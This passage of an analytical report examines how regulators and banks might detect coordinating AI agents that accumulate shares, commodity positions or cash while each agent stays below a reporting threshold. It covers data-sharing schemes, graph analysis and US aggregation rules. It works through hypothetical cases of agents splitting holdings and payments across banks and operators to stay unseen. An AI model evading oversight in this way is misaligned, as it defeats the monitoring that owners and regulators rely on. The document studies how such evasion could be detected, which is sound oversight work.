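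Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, opened a shared platform called COSMIC in April 2024 with six large banks. Once a customer has shown several warning signs, a bank can request information about the customer, provide it, or place an alert that the other banks can see. The platform covers three risks, including the misuse of companies and of trade finance. Sharing was voluntary at first, with plans to make some of it compulsory later.

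In the most ambitious scheme, five Dutch banks, including ING, ABN AMRO and Rabobank, set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to analyse their customers' payments together. A proposed law would have let them include all customers' payments except those below €100 by private customers. The national privacy regulator criticised the scheme as mass surveillance, and the finance minister told parliament that it did not comply with new EU rules, according to the Dutch trade site Nextens. Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* dates the first press report of the conflict to February 2024. The banks decided in July 2024 to wind TMNL down and look for a model that would comply (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

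Those rules are in the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which was adopted in 2024 and applies from July 2027. A Dutch government comparison, *Verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, sets out how they differ from the Dutch proposal. The regulation lets any firm with anti-money-laundering duties take part, so a bank could share data with a cryptocurrency exchange. But participants may share a customer's payment data only if the customer is associated with higher risk or they need more information to decide whether the risk is higher. The Dutch government wants to lead on this kind of sharing and planned a pilot so that the sharing could begin in earnest from mid-2027, according to a 2025 document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer).

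The EU's restriction to higher-risk customers may well be right for ordinary customers, but it is a serious problem for detecting coordinated agents. If no member of the group looks suspicious in account-level monitoring, no bank would put any member's records into the shared data. COSMIC has the same problem, and in practice so does section 314(b). TMNL's broader design might have worked, although a private customer's agent could have avoided the €100 threshold by sending $250 in three parts.

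### When nobody has the whole picture

Banks at least have supervisors who could order them to combine their records. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings for agents: one organisation governs them all, several organisations agree on shared rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. They warn that a population of agents could together acquire capabilities that no single agent has and no principal authorised.

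Detecting such a concentration of capability in open environments is an unsolved problem because no operator can see the whole population of agents. A platform sees its own agents' transcripts, a bank sees its customers' payments, and a blockchain analyst sees only transactions settled on a public blockchain. The techniques described above would let these parties combine what they know, but only if they agreed to take part and used the same identifiers for agents. Nobody can currently require that of every operator worldwide, or of an owner who runs a downloaded model at home.

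Tomašev and colleagues have proposed finding such groups by analysing graphs of agents' interactions. A cluster of agents that deal intensively with one another would stand out, even if each had modest abilities. This could work well inside a marketplace that records every interaction. Elsewhere, the records would be split among operators. If ten operators of equal size each hosted a random tenth of the agents, 90% of the links between members of a group would run between different operators, and no operator would have the records from both ends of those links.

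Even a complete graph would miss agents that never interact, so the proposal is best suited to groups that divide up work or pass resources around.

### Rules that add up holdings

Some laws avoid the need for suspicion by setting a limit and specifying whose holdings count toward it. An investor who holds 6% of a company through three firms has to disclose the stake, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Four American examples show how lawmakers have decided when several holders should count as one:

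| Rule | Threshold | What makes several holders count as one |
|---|---|---|
| Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act | More than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares | They act together in acquiring, holding, voting or selling the shares |
| Federal limits on commodity positions | Varies, for example 1,200 corn contracts in the delivery month | One person controls the trading or owns at least 10%, or the holders have an express or implied agreement |
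| Currency transaction reports | More than $10,000 in cash in one business day | The bank knows that the transactions are by or for the same person |
| The offence of structuring | No minimum | Someone splits cash transactions, alone or with others, in order to avoid a report |

The 2,000 agents could buy 5% of a $60 million company with what they accumulate in six months, and each would hold 0.0025%. If they counted as a group, section 13(d) would require disclosure within five business days of their passing 5%. In the SEC's view, a group can exist without an express agreement, because investors may act together informally.

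Even so, the rule would probably not cover owners who never agreed to anything. It applies to two or more persons acting together. Here the owners have not acted together, and the agents are not legal persons. A court might attribute an agent's conduct to its owner, but it is much less clear that the court would also attribute a common purpose the owner knew nothing about.

The rule could apply even without any agreement among the owners, because a person is a beneficial owner of shares if they have the power to vote or sell them, even if the shares belong to someone else. If one company controls how all 2,000 agents trade, it might have to count all their shares as its own. A company that only rents out the model and leaves each owner's agent to decide probably would not. Section 13(d) also has a gap that Archegos used. ESMA points out that swaps did not count toward the 5%, so Archegos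 never had to disclose its positions under that rule.

Position limits cap how much of a commodity one trader can control. A corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so at $4 a bushel it is worth $20,000. If a broker required $1,000 in margin for each contract, 1,201 agents could each hold one using what the group accumulates in less than three months. They would exceed the limit if they were counted as a single trader, but each agent's own position would be far below both the limit and the size at which brokers must report a trader's positions to the regulator.

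These limits are somewhat more promising than section 13(d) because they use control as a criterion. A person who controls trading in many accounts must add the positions together, whatever the accounts' owners know or intend. Another provision covers accounts with substantially identical trading strategies, but it applies only to a person who holds or controls positions in more than one such account. Unrelated owners would still each count separately, even if their agents were copies of one agent and happened to trade alike.

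Cash reporting is further removed from how agents operate, because it covers only notes and coins. But it shows how narrow aggregation can be, since each bank adds up only the transactions it knows about. A bank would have to report $500,000 in cash deposited for one holder in a day, however many people brought it in. If the holder spread the same cash equally over 50 banks, each would receive exactly $10,000 and none would have to report.

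The offence of structuring is meant to close that gap. It has no minimum amount and covers transactions at several institutions on different days, but it requires the purpose of evading a report. A person who controlled all 2,000 accounts and split up cash for that purpose would commit the offence. Owners who knew nothing about the splitting would not have that purpose, and a prosecutor could not charge an agent.

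All four rules can apply to a single human controller, and most can apply to owners who have agreed to act together. They would rarely apply to owners whose agents coordinate without the owners' knowledge. Lawmakers could extend the rules by treating all agents that run on the same model as one holder, but this would group hundreds of thousands of unrelated customers of a popular model and might put them over a limit immediately. Treating only agents that have coordinated as one holder would be fairer, but someone would first have to prove the coordination.

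These rules also do little to detect anyone who does not file, because section 13(d) relies on investors to disclose their own group. Disclosure rules are most useful after an investigator has found a group by other means, because they supply a legal reason to act.

### Privacy, wrongful closure and surveillance

The Dutch dispute shows how strong the privacy objection is. To find a few criminals, TMNL would have analysed the payments of millions of people whom nobody suspected. Payments can reveal illness, religion or political donations, and an agent's payments might reveal most of what its owner does.

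Techniques like Aurora's, which supporters of joint analysis cite in reply, only partly protect those details. The BIS itself cautions that encrypted personal data may still count as personal, because anyone with the key can recover them. Someone with outside information might also identify people despite the added noise, and shared model updates can reveal the records the models were trained on. A joint database would also attract criminals and hostile governments.

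A better reply is to share less. The 20 banks in the earlier example could detect a group by exchanging only counts. If the total justified it, a court could let investigators open the accounts with scores above 3. That would expose 1,350 honest owners to find 317 members, which is a real intrusion, but the records of the other 998,000 or so customers would stay closed. This approach gives up evidence that depends on comparing accounts across banks, so it would miss some groups that a full database would reveal.

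Wrongful account closure is a more immediate danger, because banks already close accounts to reduce their own risk. If the banks in the example closed every account with a score above 3, four out of five affected owners would be innocent. Sharing makes such mistakes worse, because a customer who could otherwise move to another bank may be left with no account at all if every bank can see the same error.

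Most schemes have rules against this. COSMIC's banks are supposed to let customers explain themselves before closing an account, and EU firms must assess shared information for themselves before it affects a customer. Projective Group's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Package Alert* reports advice from the European Banking Authority that a firm should not automatically reject customers because another firm in its group rated them risky. The consultancy also notes that firms may not, in principle, pass on what they learn from a partnership. How well these rules work depends on staff, who may face a penalty for keeping a criminal as a customer but none for turning away an honest one.

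Past enforcement against structuring gives some reason for concern that innocent people could be penalized. US tax authorities seized lawfully earned money from small businesses because their cash deposits looked like attempts to avoid a report, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures. When an agent controls the spending, closing the account would often punish the victim, since the agent may have diverted the owner's money. Suspending the agent's authority to spend would stop the loss and leave the owner with a working account.

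The broadest objection is to the ability itself, because a system that finds people acting together when none of them looks suspicious would also find a strike fund, a boycott or donors to a banned opposition party. Encryption offers no protection if the government decides what to search for. Independent oversight and limits on what the system can be used for would help, but a later government could remove them.

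Rules with thresholds are less dangerous in this respect, because they apply only to large holdings and define in advance what counts. A similar rule for agents could require each operator to report when the accounts its agents control together hold more than, say, 5% of a company's shares or of a market's computing capacity. The report would give the total without naming the owners. The rule would still miss a group spread over enough operators to keep each one's total below 5%.
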